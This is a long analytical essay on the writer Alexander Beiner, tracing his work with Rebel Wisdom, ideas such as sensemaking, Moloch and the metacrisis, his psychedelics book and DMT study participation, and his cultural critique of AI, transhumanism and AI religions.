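# Alexander Beiner on AI, the metacrisis and sensemaking

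## From psychedelic circles to Rebel Wisdom, up to 2022

Alexander Beiner is a writer and film-maker based in Britain who co-founded the online media platform Rebel Wisdom and now runs the publication and studio Kainos. He also wrote *The Bigger Picture* (2023), a book on psychedelics. He treats artificial intelligence as one expression of a wider cultural and spiritual crisis. If he is right, engineers could solve every technical problem of AI safety and still leave the source of the danger in place. That possibility makes a writer on culture and psychedelics relevant to the debate about AI risk.

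Beiner's interest in psychedelics came first. In the mid-2000s he was reading counterculture writers, including Terence McKenna and Ram Dass, and around that time he hosted a podcast on an early internet forum. In 2012 he co-founded a meditation school, Open Meditation. According to the biography on Rebel Wisdom's early website, he also developed live events for marketing agencies. He joined the organisers of Breaking Convention, Europe's largest conference on psychedelic science and culture, and later became an executive director there.

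His partner in Rebel Wisdom was David Fuller, a film-maker who had spent ten years at Channel 4 News, one of Britain's main television news programmes. The writer Erik Haines, quoted in P2P Foundation Wiki's *Rebel Wisdom*, dates the founding to late 2017 and the launch to 2018. Haines ties the platform's early identity to its coverage of Jordan Peterson, the Canadian psychologist who was then becoming famous for opposing a law on gender identity. On Rebel Wisdom's website, the founders wrote more broadly of a "civilisational-level crisis of ideas", in which the traditional media could no longer make sense of the world and a new counterculture was taking over that role.

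They made long filmed interviews, documentaries, essays and courses for people who distrusted the news and were also tired of the culture wars. Beiner led the written content and live events, according to The Awaken Podcast's *Episode 10 with Alexander Beiner*, and he ran weekends on "New Masculinity" with Fuller. In his short documentary *The Rise of Psychedelic Capitalism* (2021), he questioned shamans, philosophers and the heads of psychedelic ventures about the money entering their field. The platform grew to a quarter of a million subscribers, according to the University of Exeter's *Psychedelic Colloquium Archive*.

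### The vocabulary

Rebel Wisdom's circle used a set of terms that recur throughout Beiner's later writing on AI, and most of them came from somewhere else.

*Sensemaking* is the work, alone or in groups, of forming a reliable picture of a confusing world. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick established the term in academic research. His best-known case is the Mann Gulch wildfire of 1949, in which thirteen men died after their crew mistook a deadly fire for a routine one and lost any shared idea of what was happening. Rebel Wisdom's circle applied the word to whole societies and used it less precisely. In *speedrun sensemaking* (2021), the Drossbucket blogger liked the term and had attended a workshop on it, but was still "pretty vague on the details". Christopher Kavanagh and Matthew Browne, the two academics who host Decoding the Gurus, spent their episode *Making Sense about Making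 Sense of Sensemaking* (2022) mocking a conversation of two hours and forty minutes in which three leading sensemakers tried to work out what sensemaking was. A more sympathetic former guest, writing in Ecstatic Integration's *The Bigger Picture*, concedes that some of the jargon merely renamed everyday things, but finds one good idea beneath it, that people need bodily, relational and mystical ways of knowing as well as scientific ones.

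John Vervaeke, a lecturer at the University of Toronto, uses the term *meaning crisis* for a widespread loss of meaning, connection and practices that cultivate wisdom. His favourite illustration is the zombie, which is always hungry and drifts in crowds but belongs to no community. He reads the popularity of zombies in film and television as a sign of how the culture sees itself.

The term *existential risk* comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in 2002. It covers human extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom's colleague Anders Sandberg, interviewed in Unnatural Selection's *Neurotech*, gives engineered pandemics and unaligned AI as examples. A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would also count, even if everyone survived.

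*Moloch*, a god in the Hebrew Bible to whom parents sacrificed children, became a name for destructive competition through the blogger Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". One of its examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from any one farm costs every farm $1 a month. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the farmers run filters, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches the filter off earns $999, while the others drop to $699. If every farmer does the same, they all earn nothing. In his interview with Psychedelics Today, Beiner uses the name more loosely for any winner-take-all game in which people sacrifice their values to appease the system.

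*Polycrisis* and *metacrisis* are easy to confuse. Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern introduced *polycrisis* in 1993 to describe several crises that interact and worsen one another. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, for instance, the war pushed up gas and grain prices, which worsened hunger and debt in countries far from the fighting. This can be called a polycrisis even if war, hunger and debt don't share a cause. *Metacrisis* is the stronger claim that many global crises share deeper causes in how societies think, value and compete. Wilberg (2025), in *Metacrisis and AI governance*, traces the idea to Daniel Schmachtenberger, an American speaker on civilisation and risk, in about 2018. Schmachtenberger gives the example of pesticides. Regulators ban a chemical after years of harm, and manufacturers replace it with a new one that seems safer only because nobody has yet had time to find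 out what it does. Someone studying the polycrisis would look at how pesticides interact with other problems, while someone studying the metacrisis would expect a new poison after every ban until somebody changes the incentives that produce them.

Alexander's essay offers fourteen examples of Moloch and suggests that one dynamic runs through all of them. Wilberg, who is sympathetic, instead finds three separate dynamics (perverse incentives, races and evolutionary selection), which only some of the examples combine. He proposes that Moloch is best understood as a single system containing all three. That seems to me too broad a use of "single", because a civilisation can contain three destructive mechanisms without their having one root, and each might need its own remedy.

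### Schmachtenberger's argument

Schmachtenberger made the fullest case for linking public confusion to catastrophe in Rebel Wisdom's film *The War on Sensemaking*, posted on YouTube on 19 August 2019. The argument is his rather than Beiner's, though Beiner's platform gave it an audience. The film had over 125,000 views within a month, according to the notes to Rebel Wisdom's *War on Sensemaking II*, and the series eventually ran to five films.

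It starts from the observation that human choices have larger consequences than they used to, because there are more people and technology lets each of them do more. Good choices depend on good information. In Rebel Wisdom's *War on Sensemaking*, Schmachtenberger separates three ways information can fail. A speaker may be untruthful, saying something they don't believe. A truthful speaker may be wrong. And a statement may be truthful and correct but still mislead, because it doesn't represent the whole. His example is medicine. Companies can patent synthetic molecules more readily than natural ones, so they pay for large trials of drugs and few of herbs. A reader who counts the trials will mistake the absence of evidence on herbs for evidence against them.

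Schmachtenberger then argues that incentives make these failures common. Wherever one party can gain from another's mistake, it has a reason to hide or distort what it knows. Poker players bluff, for example, and a laboratory with a breakthrough in cancer research keeps quiet until it has secured the patent. He compares the result to pollution, because each deceiver keeps the gain while everyone else lives with less reliable information. Competition also favours ideas that are good at spreading, whether or not they are true, so gentle doctrines whose followers do not proselytise lose ground to those that promise heaven and threaten hell.

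In this argument, technology both raises the stakes of each decision and degrades the thinking behind it. Schmachtenberger describes humanity as running "increasingly fast through the woods increasingly blind". Thinking suffers because platforms use machine learning to find what will hold each user's attention. Borrowing a comparison from the technology critic Tristan Harris, he says the kind of AI that beats the best chess players now competes with ordinary people for their own attention, and most of them do not know it. Poor understanding in turn lets dangerous technology go ahead unexamined.

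The film also discusses AI. Schmachtenberger observes that people disagree fervently about whether it will solve a great many problems fairly safely or is the biggest risk of all, that almost anyone honest would admit to not knowing, and that the race to bring powerful AI to market continues despite the uncertainty. This is the most durable part of the film, because the argument holds even if AI turns out to be safe, as long as nobody knows yet and competitors have reasons not to wait until somebody does.

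Other parts are weaker. Schmachtenberger says that sensemaking is getting worse, but he offers no measure of how well any earlier society understood its own situation, and he traces deliberate disinformation back to Sun Tzu and the ancient art of war. A more modest version of the argument can survive that objection, because there is danger even if understanding only fails to keep up. His treatment of trust is harder to repair. He remarks that most people who are certain about climate change have never studied the primary data, and he likens their belief to religious faith. But nobody can check everything, and relying on thousands of scientists who make careers out of correcting one another is different from relying on a preacher. Because he doesn't distinguish the two, his account of broken information gives his audience little help in deciding whom to believe, including whether to believe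 him.

In the long run, he says, societies need to move entirely beyond rivalrous competition, through structures that have never existed. In the meantime, he says, people can form small groups in which nobody lies or withholds, and can stop telling the small lies that add to the pollution.

### The third attractor

Schmachtenberger returned in August 2022 for two films totalling about four and a half hours. In the mathematics of complex systems, an *attractor* is a state that a system tends to settle into. In Rebel Wisdom's *In Search of the Third Attractor*, he describes two likely attractors for a civilisation whose destructive and creative powers are both growing exponentially. One is chaotic breakdown, and the other is the oppressive control that governments build to prevent it. The "third attractor" is whatever would avoid both. Part of the difficulty is scale. In remarks collected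 in *Daniel Schmachtenberger and the third attractor* (2022), he holds that people in small groups can coordinate in ways that stop working in large ones, and that early empires used command and hierarchy instead.

AI has its own chapter in the first film, just under ten minutes long, between biotechnology and multipolar traps (Alexander's term for situations like the fish farms). So Rebel Wisdom's viewers met AI as one hazard among several, all driven by the same competition. In Wilberg's summary, though, Schmachtenberger gives AI a special place because it is a general-purpose technology that speeds up the competition, makes other risks worse, spreads easily and may come to improve itself.

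Wilberg thinks little of this would be new to someone working on AI policy, because researchers in AI governance already knew about multiple catastrophic threats and races between developers. He thinks they could learn to see civilisation itself as a misaligned system. An AI that faithfully obeys one person does not guarantee a good outcome, and neither does one that faithfully serves existing institutions, if those institutions already produce resource wars and ecological damage. He adds that AI governance tends to concentrate on preventing chaos and should give equal attention to the danger of control. Both points are directly relevant to Beiner's later argument about AI, which depends on the idea that the culture of the people building it needs as much scrutiny as the technology.

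### What Beiner himself was saying

Beiner's own emphasis in these years was on practice. In Deep Transformation's *Alexander Beiner (Part 1)*, an interview recorded in September 2021, he starts, like Schmachtenberger, from collapsing trust in institutions, which has left a "Wild West of narratives". He argues that intellect alone will not bring clarity, so people need meditation and inquiry, by which he means structured exploration of one's own experience. Rebel Wisdom's eight-week course, Sensemaking 101, took this approach by having participants cultivate a state of presence before they turned to the news.

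The two men's views were compatible, and Schmachtenberger taught on the course as a guest, according to the notes to Fuller's interview with Other Life. Still, the remedy does not address the diagnosed cause. If bad incentives spoil information, a calm and self-aware public will be harder to fool, but companies will have the same reasons to try.

### Closure and criticism

Rebel Wisdom closed in 2022. The explanation comes mainly from Fuller. An essay in America Magazine (2024) recounts that he decided to shut it down after a retreat in India. He had watched independent thinkers drift towards whatever their followers rewarded, a process known as audience capture. For people who work outside institutions, he said, "audience feedback becomes a warping factor". He had once admired Peterson but now regarded him as a boilerplate conservative commentator. In a later conversation on Other Life,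 he argued that "heterodoxy", the scene's word for independence from received opinion, had exhausted itself. His account closely fits the 2019 film, in which Schmachtenberger said that competition for attention selects for what spreads. Fuller was reporting that this had happened among the kind of people Rebel Wisdom hosted as guests.

The same America Magazine essay contains the most serious criticism of the scene. The essayist, a college teacher whose students admired such figures, criticizes Schmachtenberger and his fellow theorist Jordan Hall more than Beiner, and names Rebel Wisdom as one of their gathering places. The essayist writes, "In the light of the metacrisis, actual crises become harder to see." The essay argues that people who speak of a metacrisis claim access to something more real than the events in the news, so racism, sexism and particular wars come to seem like details,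 and people can study the whole for hours without ever taking a side in any part of it. Asked about the culture wars, Hall replied that they were "not the hill I want to die on". The essayist sees the same pattern in AI, where company leaders talk about future catastrophe while regulators overlook discrimination and exploited workers.

Critics on the left had already made a similar complaint about an event in which Beiner took part. The team at Psymposia, a non-profit media organisation, objected that the event, on "psychedelic capitalism", had avoided any debate of capitalism. They did so in a podcast episode listed with Psymposia's *Right Wing Psychedelia*.

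I would not accept the whole of this charge.

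## "The Bigger Picture", 2023: psychedelics as a response to the metacrisis

Psymposia's complaint about avoiding capitalism does not fit Beiner's own book. In *The Bigger Picture* (Hay House UK, June 2023), he keeps returning to what investors are doing to psychedelics. But his main question is how these drugs might help people find new solutions to the "existential crises" facing the species. He uses that phrase in the introduction, *The Psychedelic Renaissance*. The word *metacrisis* does not appear there, but he reasons in the same way, tracing many symptoms to a shared cause.

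### The argument

Beiner makes his case in the introduction and in interviews about the book. It has five steps.

1. The crises have their roots in how people live and what they value. Beiner's main example is mental illness, which he calls "a collective howl from the heart of consumer culture". He points to loneliness, to social media algorithms, and to children from poor families, who he says are four times as likely as richer children to suffer mental-health problems. A medicine that treats patients one at a time leaves all of this in place.
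2. New policies and tools will not be enough, because the problems change while people are working on them. In Psychedelics Today's *Alexander Beiner* (2025), he compares planning a solution to drawing a map on wet sand while the water keeps washing it away. People need to experiment and revise, so they have to change how they think as well as what they think.
3. Psychedelics can loosen fixed habits of thought. Beiner borrows an idea from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who described the *double bind*. A mother asks her child for a hug and then rejects the child who gives it, so the child cannot get it right. The way out is to see more of the situation, until other responses come into view, and Beiner thinks psychedelics can widen a person's view in this way.
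4. The drug cannot do this alone. People need to combine it with a practice such as therapy or a religious ceremony, and in a bad setting it can be dangerous.
5. People who have learned to think more flexibly can take that habit into schools, companies and families. If enough of them refuse to play destructive games, the culture changes.

At least one striking case supports the claim that psychedelics can produce new ideas. Beiner advises an organisation run by Bruce Damer, a researcher who had an insight about the origins of life during an ayahuasca session. Beiner says that the idea went through peer review and that later research supported it. Other scientists could test Damer's idea, but someone who comes back from a session with a new plan for running a school has no comparable test and may feel just as certain.

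### Moloch, Kairos and complexity tolerance

Beiner pairs Moloch, the destructive competition illustrated by the fish farms, with *Kairos*, the Greek word for the opportune moment. The notes to Psychedelics Today's *PT456* (2023) connect Kairos with the openness that psychedelics bring and with brief opportunities that people need to seize.

Beiner's example of Moloch is the psychedelics business. Between 2020 and 2022, dozens of companies raised close to $2 billion on the stock markets. Beiner worries that the market rewards profit whether or not anyone flourishes, so an experience that might have led people to question the market becomes another product in it. Even his favourite use of the drugs, creative problem-solving, is vulnerable to this, and he jokes about the consultancy Deloitte putting its whole staff on acid.

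Beiner's remarks in Accidental Gods' *#275 Seeing the Bigger Picture* illustrate the kind of opening he means by Kairos. About a month after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, he said that the world order in place since the Second World War was ending. He found this dangerous but also hopeful, because people struggle to imagine an alternative to any system while it still holds. Since billionaires and algorithms control the online town square, he suggested that people work on alternatives in private chat groups and in person.

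The idea of kairos describes a time when people might choose differently, but it does not explain what would stop the old competition from starting again a year later.

To use such a moment well, people would need what Beiner calls *complexity tolerance*, the capacity to stay with conflicting information without rushing to a simple story. His best example comes from the Israeli researcher Leor Roseman and the Palestinian peace activist Sami Awad, who studied Israelis and Palestinians who drank ayahuasca together, then brought participants to Spain for ceremonies aimed at resolving conflict. Beiner was struck by Roseman's observation that the feeling of being "all one" sometimes got in the way of an honest conversation about the conditions people lived in. Participants had to keep in mind both the unity they felt and the inequality they would go home to. The example also suggests that taking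 the drug is not enough, because the feeling of unity was itself a simple story.

### The DMT study

The book's narrative follows Beiner's part in a DMT experiment at Imperial College London. DMT is a powerful psychedelic that usually wears off within ten minutes when inhaled. The researchers wanted to find out whether they could extend the experience to half an hour.

*Psychological and physiological effects of extended DMT* (Luan, Eckernäs and colleagues, 2023) reported the results that October, four months after the book came out. The eleven volunteers, seven men and four women, were healthy and had all taken psychedelics before. Each lay in a decorated hospital room with an eye mask on and quiet music playing. A doctor injected a starting dose over 30 seconds, and a pump then delivered a slow infusion until the thirtieth minute. The team compared four dose levels, from 6 mg plus 0.63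 mg a minute up to 18 mg plus 1.88 mg a minute, with a placebo. Sessions were at least two weeks apart, and nobody received more than four doses of the drug.

During each session the volunteers rated their anxiety and the intensity of the experience from 0 to 10, while the researchers recorded their brain activity and heart rate and took blood samples. Afterwards the volunteers filled in questionnaires about mystical experience and altered consciousness.

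The method worked. Effects began within a minute, peaked at about two minutes, settled slightly below the peak and had almost gone 20 minutes after the infusion ended. Anxiety stayed low on average. Heart rate jumped at the start, by about 35 beats a minute even on the lowest dose, then fell while the experience continued. Blood levels of DMT kept rising late in the infusion but the intensity of the experience did not, which suggests that people were becoming tolerant to the drug within the session. On the two higher doses, volunteers reported more encounters with "entities" towards the end.

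In this small pilot study, one volunteer became anxious, felt chest pains and asked to stop at minute 26, though an electrocardiogram showed nothing wrong. Beiner writes that a few people dropped out because the trial was so intense. Luan and colleagues attribute the withdrawals they describe to personal reasons, but concede that some volunteers may not have wanted another dose. In a later trial, described in *Acute dose-dependent effects and self-guided titration of continuous N,N-dimethyltryptamine infusions*, 22 people received two-hour infusions, and the highest dose caused significant anxiety.

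Luan and colleagues do not name their volunteers, but Beiner identified himself as one in an interview with the paper's last author, Chris Timmermann, in Conscious Life's *Unraveling the mysteries of DMT*. He told DoubleBlind that the state resembled ayahuasca but was "clear, clean, concise". He described entering a place like outer space, full of planet-sized beings, and meeting a huge Spider Queen who taught him about intimacy. He concluded that a person's private troubles and the deepest questions about reality are not separate.

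He had also gone in with his own experiment, to look for answers to the crises facing humanity. The published study does not show whether he found them. It measured how long the effects lasted and how well people tolerated them, but did not test whether volunteers became better at solving problems. A rating for "entity encounters" records what somebody experienced and does not show that the entity exists.

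The messages in such an experience can need a lot of interpretation. Manda Scott, the host of Accidental Gods, recalled from the book that a "teaching presence" had told Beiner that human extinction would not matter in the bigger picture. Taken literally, that would remove the reason for writing a book about existential crises. Beiner replied that human survival matters very much to him on one level but not on a grander one, and that both can be true at once. That may be wise, but it is Beiner's own interpretation and was not part of the message as Scott recalled it.

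### Technology and the book's reception

AI has little place in the book as Beiner and his publisher present it. He does not mention it in the introduction, and the publisher's description lists the problems as global warming, geopolitical instability and political polarisation. His technological interest here is the internet. Jules Evans, the former Rebel Wisdom guest who reviewed the book in Ecstatic Integration, highlights its comparison of going online with taking psychedelics. In both cases people enter another reality, often in something like a trance, and meet non-human things that can influence them. On DMT these might be elves or spider queens, and online they are algorithms, memes and conspiracy theories. Evans concludes that people need the same critical judgement in both.

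The comparison anticipates Beiner's later writing on AI as a new god and is a useful warning about attention. But it hides an important difference, because a company builds a recommendation algorithm, can inspect it, profits from what it does and, unlike a spider queen, can be subpoenaed.

Independent reviews of the book are hard to find. Evans is a friend of Beiner's, and his praise also appears on Penguin Random House's page for the book, alongside praise from Robin Carhart-Harris, who founded Imperial's psychedelic research centre and co-wrote the DMT paper. Both know the field well, but neither is an independent reviewer.

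### From changed people to a changed culture

The argument is weakest where it moves from individuals to institutions. It works only if psychedelics change people in broadly helpful ways and those people can then change the systems around them.

Pace and Devenot (2021), in *Right-Wing Psychedelia*, call psychedelics "politically pluripotent", meaning that the experience can strengthen almost any politics, depending on what the person brings to it and who is around. Ernst Jünger, who had served as a German officer in occupied France, took LSD with Albert Hofmann, the chemist who discovered it. The Base, a neo-Nazi group, used LSD in a ritual in which members beheaded a stolen ram. The investigative outlet Bellingcat looked at how 75 neo-Nazis described their own radicalisation, and four of them named an LSD experience as fundamental to it.

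These cases show that psychedelics do not always make people more tolerant, but they do not establish what usually happens. Four out of 75 is a small share, and Bellingcat did not count people whom LSD had led away from the far right.

Simonsson, Lyons and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of psychedelic use on authoritarian attitudes revisited*, offer better evidence on that point. They asked people to rate their agreement with five statements from 1 to 5, such as that schools should teach children to obey authority, and averaged the answers. In the first study, of people who took psychedelics on their own initiative, the average fell from 1.87 before to 1.79 two weeks after. In the second, 28 volunteers who had never taken a psychedelic showed no significant change after a full dose of psilocybin, the active ingredient in magic mushrooms. In the third, a randomised trial with 59 depressed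 patients, scores fell by 0.03 in the psilocybin group and by 0.06 in the group taking escitalopram, an antidepressant.

This result deserves weight partly because Lyons and Carhart-Harris, who published the small 2018 study that found a drop in authoritarian views after psilocybin, also co-wrote the paper that failed to find one. The later paper's participants did start with low scores, which left little room for a drop, and Beiner could fairly reply that flexible thinking differs from disagreeing with those five statements. The survey behind *Alternative beliefs in psychedelic drug users* bears directly on sensemaking. It found that people who had recently taken psychedelics were somewhat more inclined to believe that truth is political. Recent use accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in scores, and a survey cannot show whether the drug use or the belief came first. Still,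 the finding does not support the hope that the drugs help people agree on what is real.

Beiner accepts much of the political objection. In Conscious Life's *Start Here*, he calls psychedelics "nonspecific amplifiers", the psychiatrist Stanislav Grof's phrase, and says that people on all sides of politics take them without coming to think alike. But he believes they have one fairly consistent effect, which is that people often come to see the world as alive and interconnected, with a place for them in it. *Catalysing transformational change through compound nature connectedness interventions* offers some support for this, describing experiments in which participants said they felt part of nature after taking psychedelics, although the link to greener behaviour is less certain.

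A feeling of connection does not determine how people should treat one another. Pace and Devenot quote a Nazi botanist who called connectedness with the whole of life the essence of National Socialism. They also discuss Jordan Peterson, whose fame had helped to launch Rebel Wisdom. They read him as treating the psychedelic sense that everything is connected as a reason to accept one's place in a hierarchy. If the same feeling can support either equality or hierarchy, then its political effect depends mostly on the teachers, rituals and groups around the drug.

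Beiner makes a similar criticism of the industry. He argues that changing a culture's story about psychedelics changes what people experience on them, and that patients who are told the drug repairs a fault in their brains will be less likely to ask what is wrong with the society that made them ill. He also objects to putting psychiatrists, who may never have taken a psychedelic, in charge of guides with twenty years' experience, and he expects legal treatment to go mostly to people with the money and time for it. He does not reject medical use, and he saw things he liked in Australia after legalisation. But he has moved back towards *cognitive liberty*, the principle that the state should not control what adults do to their own consciousness.

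Sanchez Petrement (2023) gives a similar account on a larger scale in *Historicizing psychedelics*, connecting the drugs' move from the counterculture into the mainstream with the rise of neoliberalism. Both accounts are persuasive, but they fit awkwardly with the book's central hope, because in both the culture has changed psychedelics far more than they have changed it.

Even if the drugs did make people less competitive, the fish farms show why escaping the game would be hard. Beiner says it "just requires enough people defecting", by which he means walking away from the game. But a farmer who runs a filter alone loses $299 a month, and those who filter come out ahead only once more than 300 of the thousand farmers do so. Even then, each is still tempted to switch the filter off. A change of heart might persuade farmers to resist that temptation, or to agree on a rule that removes it.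 Without the rule, the arrangement depends on farmers continuing to resist.

Beiner is wary of telling a whole society what to do, but he admires the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt for making specific demands about children and phones. Some schools now lock pupils' phones away at the start of the day. Beiner thinks the policy is simple and worthwhile, although he expects children to find ways round it. He thinks this is an easier problem than changing a culture. In this case, a rule that applies to everyone at once changed an institution without first changing anyone's consciousness.

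## AI as a spiritual and cultural problem: essays and interviews, 2023 to 2024

Nobody has the authority to control all the companies building AI. Beiner focused on what the people building it believe and what a culture would need to handle it well.

In June 2023, the month his book came out, Beiner spoke about AI at Psychedelic Science, a conference in Denver. MAPS, the psychedelics charity behind the event, lists him alongside De Kai, a computer scientist who worked on early machine translation. In the abstract for *The Ethics of AI and Psychedelics* (2023), the organisers describe both AI and psychedelics as hard for a finite mind to grasp, capable of good and harm, and influential over vulnerable people. They ask how people might "cultivate the wisdom to wield these godlike technologies". The comparison fits people who use AI better than the companies that make it. Someone who takes DMT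 bears most of the risk personally, while a company that releases an AI system can affect millions of people who had no say in it, however wise they are.

Beiner made his case on AI in pieces, through podcast notes, interviews and an essay. His overall argument is roughly that people build technology to fit their stories about the world. In the story behind AI, the world is a machine and the mind is a program that could leave its body. Beiner thinks this story misunderstands minds and leaves no room for anything sacred, so people may come to look for the sacred in the machine. On his account, making AI perfectly obedient would not change any of this.

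### The story behind the machine

In Adventures Through The Mind's *How Psychedelics Can Help Us Make Sense Of The Meta-Crisis*, released in March 2024, Beiner and his host began by discussing how science fiction affects the way people see themselves. They compared the mythologies of *Star Wars* and *Star Trek* and discussed technology that promises a life without friction. About an hour in, they spent nearly 13 minutes on whether AI will become a new god, then moved directly to whether the entities Beiner met on DMT were real. The pairing recalls his book's comparison of those entities with online algorithms. They also discussed how emotional resonance can lead people to believe things that aren't true.

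They also discussed the idea that how and why people solve a problem matter as much as the solution. Speaking to Accidental Gods in February 2025, Beiner traced the "why" behind modern technology as far back as the invention of writing, which he suggested was one of the first things to separate people from the natural world and from one another. Much later, during the scientific revolution, Galileo, Descartes and Hobbes rightly saw that people's impressions mislead them, and they looked for a way of observing the world that everyone could agree on. As a result, in Beiner's account, people came to see the world as a machine, then to think like machines, and "now we feel like machines".

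This history cannot by itself explain why some people race to build AI and others want to slow down, because everyone in the modern West inherited the same machine picture of the world. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, helped make current AI possible with his work on neural networks, then left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers.

### Mortal computation and the body

Beiner also refers to Hinton's idea of "mortal" computing in an argument about AI. The argument comes from his notes to a conversation with the writer Sophie Strand, published on 1 December 2023 and collected in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Kainos Podcast*.

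A neural network stores what it has learned as a long list of numbers called weights. On ordinary digital computers, engineers can copy the weights to another machine and get the same behaviour, so the network can still be run after any one machine fails. Copying works because digital chips follow instructions exactly, which takes a lot of energy.

Hinton considered giving it up in a 2022 paper on a training method called the forward-forward algorithm. In an analog circuit, voltages can represent the activity of artificial neurons, and conductances (how easily current flows through each connection) can represent the weights. The current through a connection is then the product of the two, and currents add where wires meet, so the physics of the circuit does the network's basic arithmetic with very little power.

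No two such circuits are quite alike. Each has to learn separately, and its weights depend on its own quirks, so they are of little use in other circuits. When the hardware breaks, what it learned is lost. A second circuit can still train by imitating the first one's answers, but this is slower than copying the weights and loses detail.

Beiner connects this to Marshall McLuhan's line that the medium is the message. Many creation myths have a god speak or dance the universe into being, and Beiner takes them to show that how a thing comes about reveals something about what it is. Today's AI runs on "distant servers and immortal algorithms", cut off from the embodied world, whereas a mortal computer would learn and die as a unique individual. He thinks Hinton's research may therefore bear on the old question of whether a consciousness without a body would be "truly alive".

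Mortality and embodiment are different properties, though the link is suggestive. An analog chip in a rack would be mortal without having to feed or protect itself, and a robot could have a body while its weights were backed up. Hinton's main purpose was to save energy, and by 2023 the comparison had led him to see the immortality of AI as a reason to be afraid, whereas Beiner takes it as a sign that something may be missing from AI. Thousands of copies of a digital network can each learn from different data and then pool the changes to their weights, while people have to pass on what they know by talking. That advantage helped to persuade Hinton that digital intelligence might overtake human intelligence.

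Beiner's wider view of the mind draws on cognitive science. The highlights of The Psychedelic Podcast's April interview *Navigating Complexity* (2024) include "4E" cognition, the view that thinking is embodied in a living body, embedded in surroundings, enacted through what a creature does, and extended into tools such as notebooks. He and the host discussed adding two more Es, emotion and exaptation (evolution's reuse of an old trait for a new purpose). This research gives good reasons to doubt that the human mind is a program that happens to run on a brain. It is weaker evidence about what other kinds of mind are possible, and the idea of extended thinking even allows part of a person's thinking to take place in a device.

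Functionalists, who hold that a mind depends on how a system is organised, would reject Beiner's suggestion. They define pain as the state that damage typically causes and that typically leads to wincing and avoidance, so anything with the right organisation could have it. In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers supported a related view with a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did. Her behaviour never changes, and she keeps saying that she sees red. If consciousness needed living tissue, hers would either vanish suddenly when one particular neuron was replaced or fade away while she sincerely reported no change. Chalmers found both outcomes implausible.

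A defender of embodiment can answer that the story assumes its conclusion. Neurons are living cells that use energy, respond to hormones and keep themselves alive, and a chip that did everything a neuron does might have to be alive too. The dispute remains open. Functionalism implies that a chatbot's lack of flesh does not settle whether it is conscious, but it does not imply that any present chatbot is.

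Beiner's other sympathies make it harder for him to settle the question that way. The Psychedelic Podcast also lists panpsychism, the view that mind is present in some degree throughout nature, among the subjects he discussed. In his notes to a February 2024 conversation with Josh Schrei, who makes the mythology podcast The Emerald, Beiner suggests that an "animate worldview" might be essential to getting through the metacrisis. If rivers and mountains are alive in some sense, he needs a reason to say that a data centre is not. The danger from AI does not depend on the answer, because software can deceive people or break into a network without feeling anything.

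### AI religions and the Merge

Around September 2024, Beiner published *Get Ready for AI Religions: Sam Altman, Transhumanism and The Merge* on Substack. "The Merge" refers to a 2017 blog post by Altman, who now runs OpenAI.

Altman argued that humans would be "the first species ever to design our own descendants" (quoted in The Nation, 2026). He believed people could either serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one) and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or work out how to merge with the machines. He thought merging was the better chance, and that it had already begun, because phones and social media were steering what people did and felt. Merging might eventually mean electrodes in the brain, or just a close friendship with a chatbot.

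Altman's hope has a longer history in *transhumanism*, the movement to overcome human biological limits through technology. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), the biologist Julian Huxley, an outspoken eugenicist, popularised the word in 1957. Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru, two critics of the AI industry, argue that eugenic attitudes persist in the movement and its offshoots. One offshoot is cosmism, whose advocate Ben Goertzel expects merging with technology to fulfil "most of the promises of religions".

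In the Accidental Gods interview, Beiner summarised his own view of transhumanists, among whom he included Altman. He said they want to upload themselves into machines, and called their outlook "a sort of inversion of Christianity". In his account, it has a transcendent moment in the future, when people escape the flesh and live for ever, but nothing sacred. By the sacred he means something beyond social games, something people can live and feel together but cannot measure or fully define. He is right about uploading, at least as an aspiration, since Altman told MIT Technology Review in 2018 that he assumed his brain would be uploaded to the cloud.

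The comparison with Christianity is less exact, because Christians traditionally hope for the resurrection of the body, not an escape from it. The wish to leave matter behind is closer to the beliefs of the Gnostics, ancient sects who often thought of the physical world as a prison. In the same interview, Beiner praises the Gnostics for their account of the ego and says that Western people need a story in the prophetic tradition, with forward movement and a mission larger than themselves. Many people in AI already have such a story. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) describes how Altman places generative AI after the agrarian and industrial ages, as the next stage of history. Beiner objects to a mission with nothing sacred in it. But an engineer who believes that AI will cure diseases is also serving something beyond the self, and an outsider would struggle to tell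 whether that mission is sacred or just ambitious.

Others had made Beiner's prediction earlier. The Conversation's *Gods in the machine* predicted sects devoted to AI within years or even months, because chatbots inspire the same awe and terror as encounters with the divine. Marginal Revolution's *AI Worship* (2023) suggested that apps would first answer the question of what Jesus would say, then let users talk to a personal Jesus or Ram. The AIs would find new readings of old texts and beat human clergy in argument, and new faiths would split off or combine. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* describes an earlier church, Way of the Future, which the self-driving car engineer Anthony Levandowski founded to worship an AI divinity. He later returned to the mainstream of the industry.

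How well the prediction has held up depends on what counts as a religion. Inken Prohl, a scholar of religion at Heidelberg, would say that it has already come true. Prohl (2026), in *AI and Religion*, argues that AI has become a religion through how people discuss and engage with it, and "not because people worship machines". One of Prohl's examples is Altman's phrase "magical intelligence in the sky". In the Center for Humane Technology's *Greg Epstein on the "Tech-God Complex"*, the entrepreneur Avi Schiffmann compares talking to an AI with talking to God, an ever-present listener who does not judge. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds that the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil dreamed of freeing the mind from the body long before ChatGPT.

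Metaphors are easy to use, though, and they don't show that anyone has changed how they live. The historian Thomas Moynihan, quoted in New Savanna's *The Christian resonance of AI Apocalypse* (2024), points out that people who want to speed AI up and people who want to make it safe both expect a threshold beyond which everything recognisably human may disappear. But the safety camp wants to prevent this, whereas Christians who expect the Last Judgement don't usually try to stop it. A warning may also be correct even if it sounds like prophecy.

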